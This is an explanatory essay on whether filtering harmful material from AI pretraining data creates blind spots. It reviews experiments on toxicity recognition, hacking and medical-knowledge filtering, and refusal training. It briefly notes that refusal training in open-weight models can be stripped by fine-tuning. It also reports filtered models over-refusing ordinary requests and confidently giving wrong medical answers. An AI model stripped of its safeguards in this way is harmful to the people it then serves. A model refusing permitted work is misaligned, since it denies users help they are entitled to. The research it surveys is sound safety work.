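# Leaving harmful material out of AI training data: does it create blind spots?

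## What is left out of training data for safety, and why might that matter?

Data filtering means removing chosen material from an AI model's training data before training. Much of this filtering removes duplicate pages, spam and garbled text. For safety, developers also remove insults and threats, pornography, weapons-related knowledge, hacking techniques and private details about people, hoping that a model never trained on such material will not reproduce it. But that model might also fail to notice the material, misread it or handle it badly. A blind spot is a measurable loss of this kind caused by leaving the material out of training.

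Medicine is a useful comparison because researchers kept groups such as pregnant women out of drug trials to protect them, which left doctors to treat those groups with little evidence. This history spans decades, so it includes both the problems caused by leaving people out and the attempts to fix them.

### Where the filter sits

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a large model in stages. They first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict text (or images, or biological sequences) from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and gives the model its broad base of information. In post-training, developers shape the model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller,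 chosen set of data, or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. At this stage a chat model learns to answer questions and to refuse some of them.

A safety filter removes material before pretraining, so it affects what the model can know. Refusal training comes later and mostly affects what the model will output, while the knowledge stays in place. The main reason to intervene so early is that developers find it extremely hard to remove a capability once a pretrained model has it, as Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

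### How a filter works

The simplest filters block known harmful websites, drop any page that contains certain words, or limit how many such words a page may contain. These methods are common and take little computing power, but *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that blocklists can accidentally remove a large amount of data. They also ignore context, which is needed to distinguish "virus" in virology from "virus" in computer security. A classifier, a small model trained to score text for one property, can take context into account. *Position* (2026), a paper about how alignment tools could serve censors, adds that word and website lists are suited to removing specific facts, while classifiers can also remove abstract concepts and viewpoints.

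Many pipelines combine word lookup with a classifier, because running a classifier over every document takes far more compute than looking up words. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of biological-weapons knowledge by the open research group EleutherAI, uses this kind of filter.

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, and 100 of them give practical instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. A list of laboratory terms flags 600 documents, including 95 of the harmful ones, but misses the other five because they use slang. The classifier then gives each flagged document a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means "more likely harmful". The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

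| Threshold | Documents removed | Harmful ones removed | Harmless ones removed (false positives) | Harmful ones left in (false negatives) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 94 | 206 | 6 | 31% | 94% |

Precision is the share of removed documents that were harmful (80 of 120 in the first row). Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter caught (80 of 100). Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision.

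The lower threshold removes 206 harmless documents, only about 2% of the harmless material, but the loss is very uneven. The word list flagged 505 harmless documents, and the lower threshold removes two in five of them. The flagged documents are presumably vaccine histories, veterinary manuals and public-health guides that share a vocabulary with the dangerous instructions. If filtering creates a blind spot in legitimate work, it would probably be in these subjects.

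By default, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. When they filtered more aggressively, larger models could still learn the wanted subjects from what remained while staying weak on the unwanted one, although performance dropped somewhat on all subjects.

Harmful material that filters miss also matters, because a model can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of those documents quoted a French sentence or two, and the model learned basic French from them. They use this example to argue for token filtering, which removes only the words and word pieces (tokens) that concern the unwanted subject. Document filtering removes the whole document, so it has to discard a good deal of harmless text to catch a short harmful passage.

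### What developers remove

The categories differ in how likely their removal is to create blind spots. Toxic language is mostly a matter of manner and intent. An insult can consist entirely of ordinary words, which would still appear elsewhere in the training data if a filter removed every insult. Sexual content ranges from child abuse material to adult pornography, and a crude filter can also remove sex education. Knowledge about weapons and hacking is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work as well as serious harm. For example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may need some of the same pages. The worry with personal data is that a model will memorize a home address and repeat it to a stranger, and it is hard to see what useful understanding a model would lose without the address.

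Most leading developers do at least basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the full paper behind EleutherAI's summary, add Anthropic. What the developers describe varies a great deal:

- Cohere, a Canadian company, removes known websites for child sexual exploitation and for sexual content, then applies a classifier that takes out low-quality text, including more sexual content. This comes from *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of that name.
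- Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists hate speech, dangerous instructions and sexually explicit material among the outputs that the company wants to prevent. The filter that its safety section specifies is for "certain personal information and other sensitive data".
- Reflection, an American developer, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. (Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model.) The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, to reduce memorization, along with sexual and similar "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future.
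- Among models trained on biological sequences, Evo 2 omits the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and ESM3-open omits a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the safeguard of choice in this field.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, provides the clearest recent example of filtering out hacking knowledge. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company removed cyber-related data from both the training data and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that works by reward, while trying to preserve general coding skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports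 that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

The reduction is real but fairly small, and K3.1 Pro still outscored its predecessor. One plausible explanation is that much of hacking skill is coding skill, which Moonshot chose to keep. The 9.5-point gap also reflects two changes, so it does not isolate the effect of the missing training data. Defenders also have to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them, so some of the lost skill would probably have helped people fix their software.

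### How little they disclose

Moonshot at least published a comparison. In a summary of its own study, EleutherAI observed that some providers reported filtering for safety, but none described the method, the amount removed or the measured effect on the model. The Beam report is more than 150 pages long, but it covers the pretraining filter in one paragraph and doesn't state how much text Reflection removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) had to read 55 technical reports and related papers to work out which strategies developers use against harmful content, which they sorted into eight types in *What Are They Filtering Out?*

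EleutherAI cites competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits as reasons developers say little about their training data, and Bengio and colleagues accept that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Developers could disclose more without revealing the data itself. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal, Sam and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report card for every dataset, which would show how safety scores are distributed across a sample and how often various kinds of harmful content appear per million tokens.

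An outsider can therefore learn very little from the word "filtered" alone. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) says that most language-model pretraining uses simple filters, for particular web addresses or explicit profanity, that remove only a small amount of harmful content. Maini and colleagues also found toxic text in datasets filtered this way. A model trained on such data is still exposed to harmful material, so its behavior provides little evidence of what thorough removal would do. Better evidence comes from training two otherwise matching models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The models used in these comparisons are small by commercial standards. The largest that Rathi and Radford trained has 1.8 billion parameters and EleutherAI's have 6.9 billion, while Beam has about 501 billion.

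### Two opposing intuitions

The argument for removal is that a model cannot misuse or leak what it never learned. EleutherAI's example is that a model that never learned how to build a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a request. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because users can remove refusal training with a little fine-tuning and the developer cannot recall the files or monitor their use. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to supply it. The argument is weakest here, because a capable model may work from documents the attacker pastes in, or piece together the missing knowledge from related subjects.

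Jeff Wu, a machine-learning researcher, argued the opposing view in a 2021 post, *Filtering vs finetuning*. Wu considered a developer who wants an anti-racist language model. If the developer deletes racist documents, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and the model may manage to write it by combining what it knows about essays with statements that resemble the thesis. Wu's alternative was to keep the racist documents, use pretraining for "learning knowledge", and use fine-tuning to teach the model to argue against the thesis. In what Wu called "a very imperfect analogy", parents who want to raise an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, rather than shelter them from it.

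Wu conceded that fine-tuning is harder than filtering because it requires good examples, probably human labor, and difficult decisions about how the model should behave. But in Wu's view, filtering only postpones those decisions. Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, since better models could infer the intent behind a racist essay without having seen one like it. Fine-tuning, meanwhile, would need fewer examples. The post contains no experiment, and Wu had no strong opinion about what developers should do at the time. Rathi and Radford cite it for the concern that a model may need to know undesired material to respond to it properly, for example by refusing.

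The case for removal mainly concerns adversaries who want something harmful out of the model, while Wu's concerns developers who want the model to behave well when harmful material comes up in a conversation. Both could be right if the same examples teach a model to produce harmful material and to notice and handle it.

### Four abilities

Whether they are the same examples is a matter for experiment, and the experiments test four abilities separately.

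Production is the ability to write toxic text or to answer questions correctly about a removed subject. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tested production with medical exam questions and with common health questions that required a written answer.

Recognizing is the ability to tell whether a text belongs to the category. Researchers can test for it by asking the model directly or by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether the model's internal activations separate texts in the category from other texts.

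Reasoning about the material means drawing sound conclusions from it. EleutherAI tested this by giving a model trained on filtered data a scientific abstract and asking it questions that the abstract answers.

Responding properly means refusing dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones that look similar. Both need to be measured, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first and be useless. In Reflection's conversational tests, for instance, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

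Losing one ability does not necessarily mean losing the others. Someone who knows no Finnish can reliably separate letters written in Finnish from those in English because the Finnish looks unfamiliar, and can follow an instruction to hand every Finnish letter to a colleague. But they could not write a threat in Finnish or tell which of the letters contains one.

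## Does removing toxic text make a model worse at recognizing toxicity?

In most experiments, removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity, but the loss is small unless the filter is severe. None of the experiments used a model as large as current commercial ones. Online platforms use language models to moderate comments, so these models need to recognize abuse even though they should never write it.

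### Training on less toxic text

The main evidence comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023). They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the data each time, such as its age, its sources or how strictly they filtered it. The toxicity experiments used two public collections: C4, a 2019 snapshot of English web pages, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, research papers and code.

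Longpre and colleagues scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 using Perspective, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums. They removed every document that scored above a threshold, trying five thresholds from 0.95 (which removed 2% of C4) down to 0.3 (39%). They also tried a list of banned words and an inverse toxicity filter, which removes the least toxic documents. The inverse filter removed the 8% of C4 that scored below 0.06, so toxic text made up a slightly larger share of the rest.

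Before testing recognition, they gave every model the same fine-tuning on labeled examples of toxic and harmless text, so any consistent difference between the models had to come from pretraining. The tests came from three datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive posts and the stereotypes they imply. ToxiGen covers subtle hostility toward minority groups, often without slurs. DynaHate contains hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, and the team used its third and fourth rounds.

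Each score below is the percentage chance that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50. The last column is the average change relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |
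| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |
| Banned words | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% |

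The losses are under 2% at thresholds of 0.5 and above. They jump at 0.3, almost entirely on DynaHate. Given one hateful and one harmless text from round 4, the unfiltered model ranks the pair wrongly about 16% of the time, and the most heavily filtered model about 24%. On ToxiGen, the same filter lowered the score by less than one point.

Results on the Pile followed a similar trend, but without the jump. The strictest filter there removed 40% of the data and lowered average recognition by 2.7%. The 5.2% loss on C4 is a single result from one collection, so it probably shouldn't be taken as typical of heavy filtering.

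The filters did reduce toxic output. Longpre and colleagues gave the C4 models harmless prompts and had them continue each one 25 times. The unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 41.8% of prompts, compared with 19.8% for the model trained with the strictest filter. The inverse filter produced the best toxicity recognition on all four tests but raised the combined measure of toxic output by 15.6%. The team recommended inverse filters to developers whose models have to work on toxic material, since later training can curb toxic output.

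Some of these differences are too small to trust on their own. Longpre and colleagues pretrained each model only once, because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance. Their appendix gives two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, which may indicate the size of that variation. On Social Bias Frames the two scores are 91.2 and 93.1, and against the higher one, the inverse filter's two-point gain shrinks to 0.1. The averages across all four tests are much closer, at 88.9 and 88.8. The best evidence that filtering weakens recognition is that the average score fell with every stricter threshold, on both collections.

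Fine-tuning did not close the gaps, even after 10,000 steps on labeled examples, so a developer who filters first may not be able to fully restore recognition by teaching it later. Because the scores came from fine-tuned models, they don't show how well a filtered model would do if asked, without that training, whether a comment was abusive. Longpre and colleagues suspected that the results would be similar but did not test this.

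### Is it the toxicity or the amount of text?

A toxicity filter also shrinks the training data, which could make a model worse at everything. Longpre and colleagues raised this possibility about their question-answering results. They tested the C4 models on about 30 question sets unrelated to toxicity, drawn from Wikipedia, web pages, science exams and other sources. Average performance fell by 0.7% when the filter removed 5% of the data, by 2.0% when it removed 24%, and by 2.7% when it removed 39%. The inverse filter raised performance by 1.7%.

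*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested how removing toxic text affects the general performance of BabyLMs, small models trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.39% of the training corpus. Removing them slightly lowered general performance, but removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences lowered it just as much, so the loss seems to come from having less text. The experiment did not test whether the models could recognize toxicity.

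For recognition, the amount of text looks like a weak explanation. In the conference version of their paper, Longpre and colleagues (2024) list the size of every dataset and the training settings. Each model trained for 88,064 steps, on 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens per step. If every sequence was full, that comes to:

88,064 × 4,096 × 512 ≈ 185 billion tokens

Unfiltered C4 contained 226 billion tokens, and 194 billion remained after the 0.7 filter. The three mildest filters therefore left more text than was used in training, but recognition still fell. The 0.5 and 0.3 filters left 171 billion and 137 billion tokens, so some text was repeated in training. Repetition may explain part of the drop at 0.3, where training made about 1.35 passes through the data.

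Other experiments in the same study also suggest that the amount of text removed was not the main cause. A quality filter that removed 54% of C4, keeping pages that resembled Wikipedia and books, raised average recognition by 1.8%. Removing all code and mathematics, which made up 19% of the Pile, changed average recognition by only 0.2%. Removing books, which made up 7%, lowered it by 1.3%. Books and web pages had the highest concentrations of text that Perspective marked as toxic.

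So the kind of text a filter removes matters more than the amount. But a toxicity filter may remove more than toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average and also scored higher on text quality. They attributed this to books, which tend to be well edited but contain strong language and sex. A strict filter therefore probably removes a lot of fiction and emotional dialogue along with the abuse. A model might need such writing to judge tone, and losing it could also explain some of the decline in question answering.

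### Training on more toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of adding toxic text rather than removing it. They kept the amount of clean C4 text constant, at about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. The 4chan share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. For each mixture, they trained two models with different random seeds, using the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters.

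This design avoids the main weakness of a filtering experiment, because no model loses any clean text. Li and colleagues tested recognition without fine-tuning the models on the task. They showed each model four worked examples and then asked whether a ToxiGen text was toxic. Recognition improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose.

One weakness of the design is that models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% with 20% toxic text, then fell to 31.4% with 25% toxic text. Guessing gets 25% on this test, so the models are limited even at their best. Li and colleagues did not report the same comparison for recognizing toxicity.

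Li and colleagues then examined the attention heads of two of the models, one trained only on C4 and one trained with 25% 4chan text. Each model has 384 of these heads, which move information between positions in a text. For each head, they recorded activations on 8,960 ToxiGen texts, fitted a linear probe for toxicity to four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the probe is accurate, the head carries usable information about toxicity.

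On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 4chan. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (p = 0.0002), so the gain is statistically clear but small. The test appears to treat the heads of two trained models as its sample, so it can't show how much the difference would vary if the team repeated the training. Li and colleagues put more weight on the best heads. The model trained with 4chan had more heads with high accuracy, which are the ones a developer would use to control toxic output.

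They also identified the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's internal direction for toxicity. About 11 were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan, compared with about six in the model trained without it. In both models, many of the rest were word fragments with no obvious connection to toxicity.

4chan is an extreme source, and it differs from C4 in more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and full of slang, so a model trained on them might do better on ToxiGen because it has learned how people write on forums. Ordinary forum posts with the abuse removed would have been a useful control, but the experiment did not include them.

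Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, did include such a control. They reran the last four billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered its data for toxicity, and replaced some documents with Reddit posts. In one version, the posts included only sentences that a classifier scored as non-toxic. In another, they also included the toxic and possibly toxic sentences, which made up about 115 million tokens. The baseline was the original OLMo 1B.

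Wang and colleagues fitted linear probes to each model's last layer, using public comments that were either toxic or harmless. They ran each method three times. The original model recognized toxicity worst. Training on toxic Reddit text improved recognition, but training on non-toxic Reddit text did not, so familiarity with forum writing doesn't seem to be enough. Extra training can't explain the gain either, because the team replaced documents instead of adding them.

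The toxic and possibly toxic sentences made up less than 3% of the text in that final stretch. If so little can produce a measurable improvement, the toxic text that an ordinary filter misses may also preserve some of a model's ability to recognize toxicity. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and text used at the very end of pretraining may influence a model unusually strongly.

### Does better recognition make toxicity easier to control?

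Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know how a model behaves after post-training. Their base models wrote more toxic text as 4chan's share of the training data rose toward 20%. The models' ranking by toxicity changed when the team applied activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. They steered the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes, at three strengths.

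The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores measure, from 0 to 100, how toxic each model's continuations are when it is given prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic replies. Prediction error measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for every number in the table.

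| Steering | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Prediction error: clean | Prediction error: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

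At every steering strength, the model trained on 4chan text wrote less toxic text than the clean model. The benefit was largest at 10% 4chan text. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues regard the 10% figure as specific to their small models and advise developers to find their own by experiment.

Medium and strong steering raise prediction error more in the 4chan model than in the clean one, so it is fairer to compare the two models at similar prediction error. Error is about the same with medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model does much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 against the clean model's 19.82 (lower is better), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 14.28 against 13.33.

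The team found the same pattern as with steering when they used direct preference optimization, a form of post-training that teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The clean model then had a ToxiGen score of 38.86 and the 10% model had 27.45. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were much closer, at 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the 10% model. Perspective scored the output in all these tests, so "less toxic" means less toxic according to the same classifier that Longpre and colleagues used for filtering.

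### Why a rare concept might be hard to isolate

Li and colleagues propose a mechanism based on superposition, an idea from earlier research on neural networks. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. When it has more concepts than dimensions, it can't put every concept's direction at right angles to all the others, so some have to overlap. Li and colleagues hypothesize that a concept that rarely appears in the training data overlaps more with others.

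They measure the overlap with a quantity called entanglement. Let vᵢ be the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. Then:

Entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

For vectors of length 1, the product vᵢ · vⱼ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposites. Taking the absolute value counts opposite directions as entangled too, because moving toward one always means moving away from the other.

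Suppose a model represents three concepts in only two dimensions. If it spaces them evenly, each lies along a line 60 degrees from the other two and has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If it instead puts two of the lines 20 degrees apart and the third 80 degrees from both, the third concept's entanglement falls to 0.17, but that of the two close together rises to 0.94. The hypothesis is that filtering out toxic text tends to leave toxicity as one of the two concepts that are close together.

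If toxicity shares most of its direction with another feature, such as slang, a probe will tend to mistake harmless slang for abuse. Steering along the toxicity direction also changes the neighboring feature. In the crowded pair, a shift of one unit along the toxicity direction moves the activations 0.94 units along the neighbor's direction, compared with 0.5 when the directions are evenly spaced.

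A formula called the Welch bound limits how well any model can avoid this. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the highest entanglement must be at least:

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

Li and colleagues tested their hypothesis on a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions:

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = √(8 / 44) ≈ 0.43

At least one concept must therefore have an entanglement of 0.43 or more, no matter how the toy model arranges its directions. Li and colleagues also use 0.43 as a minimum for the average, but the formula limits only the most entangled concept.

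The 12 concepts were short sequences of symbols, four from each of three simple generators. The team reduced the amount of data from one generator and trained the toy model ten times on each dataset. The sequences from that generator were more entangled than the rest. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8.

This supports the hypothesis in a very simple setting, but the link to real language models is indirect. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in their Olmo models, where the number of concepts is unknown. The probe results are consistent with toxicity having become less entangled. The prediction errors fit less well, because less entanglement should have meant fewer side effects, yet strong steering did more damage to the model that had seen 4chan (3.23) than to the clean one (2.88). This comparison may be unreliable,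 since the same nominal steering strength may push the two models by different amounts.

The Welch bound also becomes much less restrictive as models grow. The formula never gives more than 1/√M, however large N is, and for the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues report for Olmo-1B, that is about 0.03. A large model therefore has enough dimensions to keep toxicity nearly separate from everything else. Training may not make it do so, since even the concepts with plenty of training data in the toy model ended up far above their minimum of 0.43.

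The mechanism would apply to any rare concept, but recognition followed a different pattern in experiments that removed medical text. This may be because medical writing has a distinctive vocabulary, which insults often lack.

### Contrary results and larger models

An earlier experiment found no loss. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) mainly tested whether to label toxic text instead of removing it, but they also trained filtered models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters for comparison. They replaced every passage that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above with non-toxic text, so the amount of data stayed the same.

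Prabhumoye and colleagues then gave each model 32 examples and asked it to classify new posts, for instance as offensive, lewd or intentionally insulting. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones, although the researchers had expected filtering to hurt performance. This result is evidence against the blind-spot hypothesis.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the filters removed different amounts of text. The filter used by Prabhumoye and colleagues removed only 4.14% of the passages in their corpus. The same threshold removed 24% of C4 for Longpre and colleagues, because they used different data and scored whole documents. Their 0.9 filter is a closer match. It removed 5% of C4 and lowered recognition by 0.9%, an effect that would be easy to miss. This milder filter also had less effect on output, reducing the chance of toxic text by 17%. Light filtering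 appears to do little harm to recognition, but also to reduce toxic output only modestly.

Post-training can improve recognition too. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a model to produce less toxic text. The method improved a three-billion-parameter Llama model's detection of implicit hate speech on Twitter. Wang and colleagues found that all their models recognized toxicity better after being trained to follow instructions. Neither experiment shows that post-training can fully make up for a pretraining filter, and results from Longpre and colleagues suggest that it can't, at least in models of 1.5 billion parameters.

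That is also the largest size at which any of these experiments compared filtered and unfiltered pretraining. Reflection's Beam is more than 300 times larger. Bigger models generally learn more from rare examples, so the toxic text that a filter misses might be enough for them to learn to recognize toxicity. If Jeff Wu was right that better models can infer racist intent without having seen similar essays, they may also need fewer examples of abuse to recognize it.

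But larger models can be more sensitive to their training data. Longpre and colleagues also measured how much performance drops when the pretraining text and the test come from different years. Each year of mismatch lowered scores by 0.41 points on average for their 1.5-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.08 for models of 20 million parameters. They did not report a similar comparison for toxicity filters, so it is unknown whether the effect of filtering grows or shrinks with model size.

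## Can a model recognize a subject that was removed from its training?

A model trained without medical text can usually recognize a medical question even though it can't answer it, but it may have much more trouble telling branches of medicine apart. Both findings come from Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine from their training data and tried to keep everything else, especially biology. They chose medicine because their models were too small to show measurable skill at anything dangerous.

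### How the experiment removed medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used the full collection and versions filtered in three different ways.

Their definition of medicine covers knowledge that could be useful in a clinic, such as symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology, viruses and neurology. It excludes public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and childcare, so the filtered models could still be trained on a fair amount of text about health.

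Labeling single words is harder than labeling documents, because few texts come with word-level labels. The team started by applying a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many features that are easier to interpret, to Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. They found about 600 features that respond to medical text. They labeled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring words that activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that required little enough computation to run on the whole collection.

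Suppose a page contains the sentence "After lunch the nurse injected heparin and closed the window", and the classifier marks "injected heparin" as medical. The three methods treat it differently:

| Method | What the model reads | What it is trained to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The whole sentence, unless the page as a whole counts as medical | Every word it reads |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "injected heparin" |
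| Token removal | The sentence with a placeholder for each medical word | Every word except the hidden ones |

Loss masking and token removal are both forms of token filtering. Loss masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model can still learn something about medical words by reading them. Token removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

Document filtering is much less precise. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the words in them were medical, so this method discarded roughly as much non-medical text as medical text. It also kept many documents that contained medical words: about 59% of the collection, given that only about 23% of all documents contained no medical words and assuming that every removed document contained some.

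### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford measured how badly each model predicts the text of medical research papers, and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. For the largest model, removing tokens was equivalent to training with about 7,000 times less compute, and filtering documents to about 30 times less. Both reductions were greater for larger models.

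These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. The team gave each model training text in proportion to its number of parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size:

Equivalent size ≈ actual size / √(compute factor)

Token removal: 1,816 million / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters

Document filtering: 1,816 million / √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

The largest model with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model around one-eightieth its size, or 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the factor of 7,000 is probably only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

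Loss masking directly changes which words a model learns to predict, so prediction error is not an entirely fair measure. The team also gave the largest models multiple-choice exams. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They roughly matched the unfiltered model on other sciences and on non-scientific subjects, although token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reused this setup with models of up to about one billion parameters. They found that token filtering raised error more than document filtering did on questions in medicine (3.04 versus 1.27) and biology (1.01 versus 0.44).

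The models also wrote answers to health questions that people often search for online, and another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged them. Relevant and coherent answers were roughly three to four times rarer with token filtering than with no filtering, and correct answers were roughly 10 to 20 times rarer. Document filtering caused smaller drops.

The sample answers illustrate this loss. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described a sore throat and a runny nose. All three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant low temperature, and the document-filtered one answered that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. None of the filtered models' published sample answers includes "I don't know" or anything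 like it. A user would have to know some medicine to spot the more plausible errors.

### Telling medical text from everything else

Rathi and Radford tested recognition by fitting linear probes to each model's activations to separate medical tokens from non-medical ones, using about two million labeled tokens. Probes on filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on unfiltered ones. The gap was widest for small models trained with token filtering and closed as the models grew.

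A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe also learns from labeled medical text, which the filtered model was never trained on. Refusal training is a more practical test because the model has to use the information to decide what to refuse.

For this test, the team fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained to chat, to refuse health questions in a single sentence and respond normally to general requests. The general requests came from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions, after the team had removed its medical questions. They then tested the models on new requests of both kinds, repeating the training with three random seeds.

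The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but didn't refuse notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

That last result depends partly on how the model is trained to refuse. In a second version of the experiment, the team trained the models to refuse by outputting a single special marker instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few ordinary requests, and its refusal rate on health questions was only slightly below the unfiltered model's. The advantage of token removal appeared in both versions, so it is the more reliable finding.

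This is good news for developers who worry that a model can't refuse what it doesn't know. But the test was fairly easy, because the ordinary requests had nothing to do with medicine. A harder test would have included questions the model should still answer but that use some of the same words, such as questions about cell biology or pregnancy. If a model refuses because a question looks unfamiliar, it might also refuse harmless questions about any subject that was rare in its training, such as falconry.

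### Telling one branch of medicine from another

Models trained with token filtering had more trouble with finer distinctions. Rathi and Radford fitted probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, using papers from medRxiv, a website where medical researchers post their work before peer review. The token-filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered and document-filtered models. All the models were about equally good at telling either subject from non-medical text.

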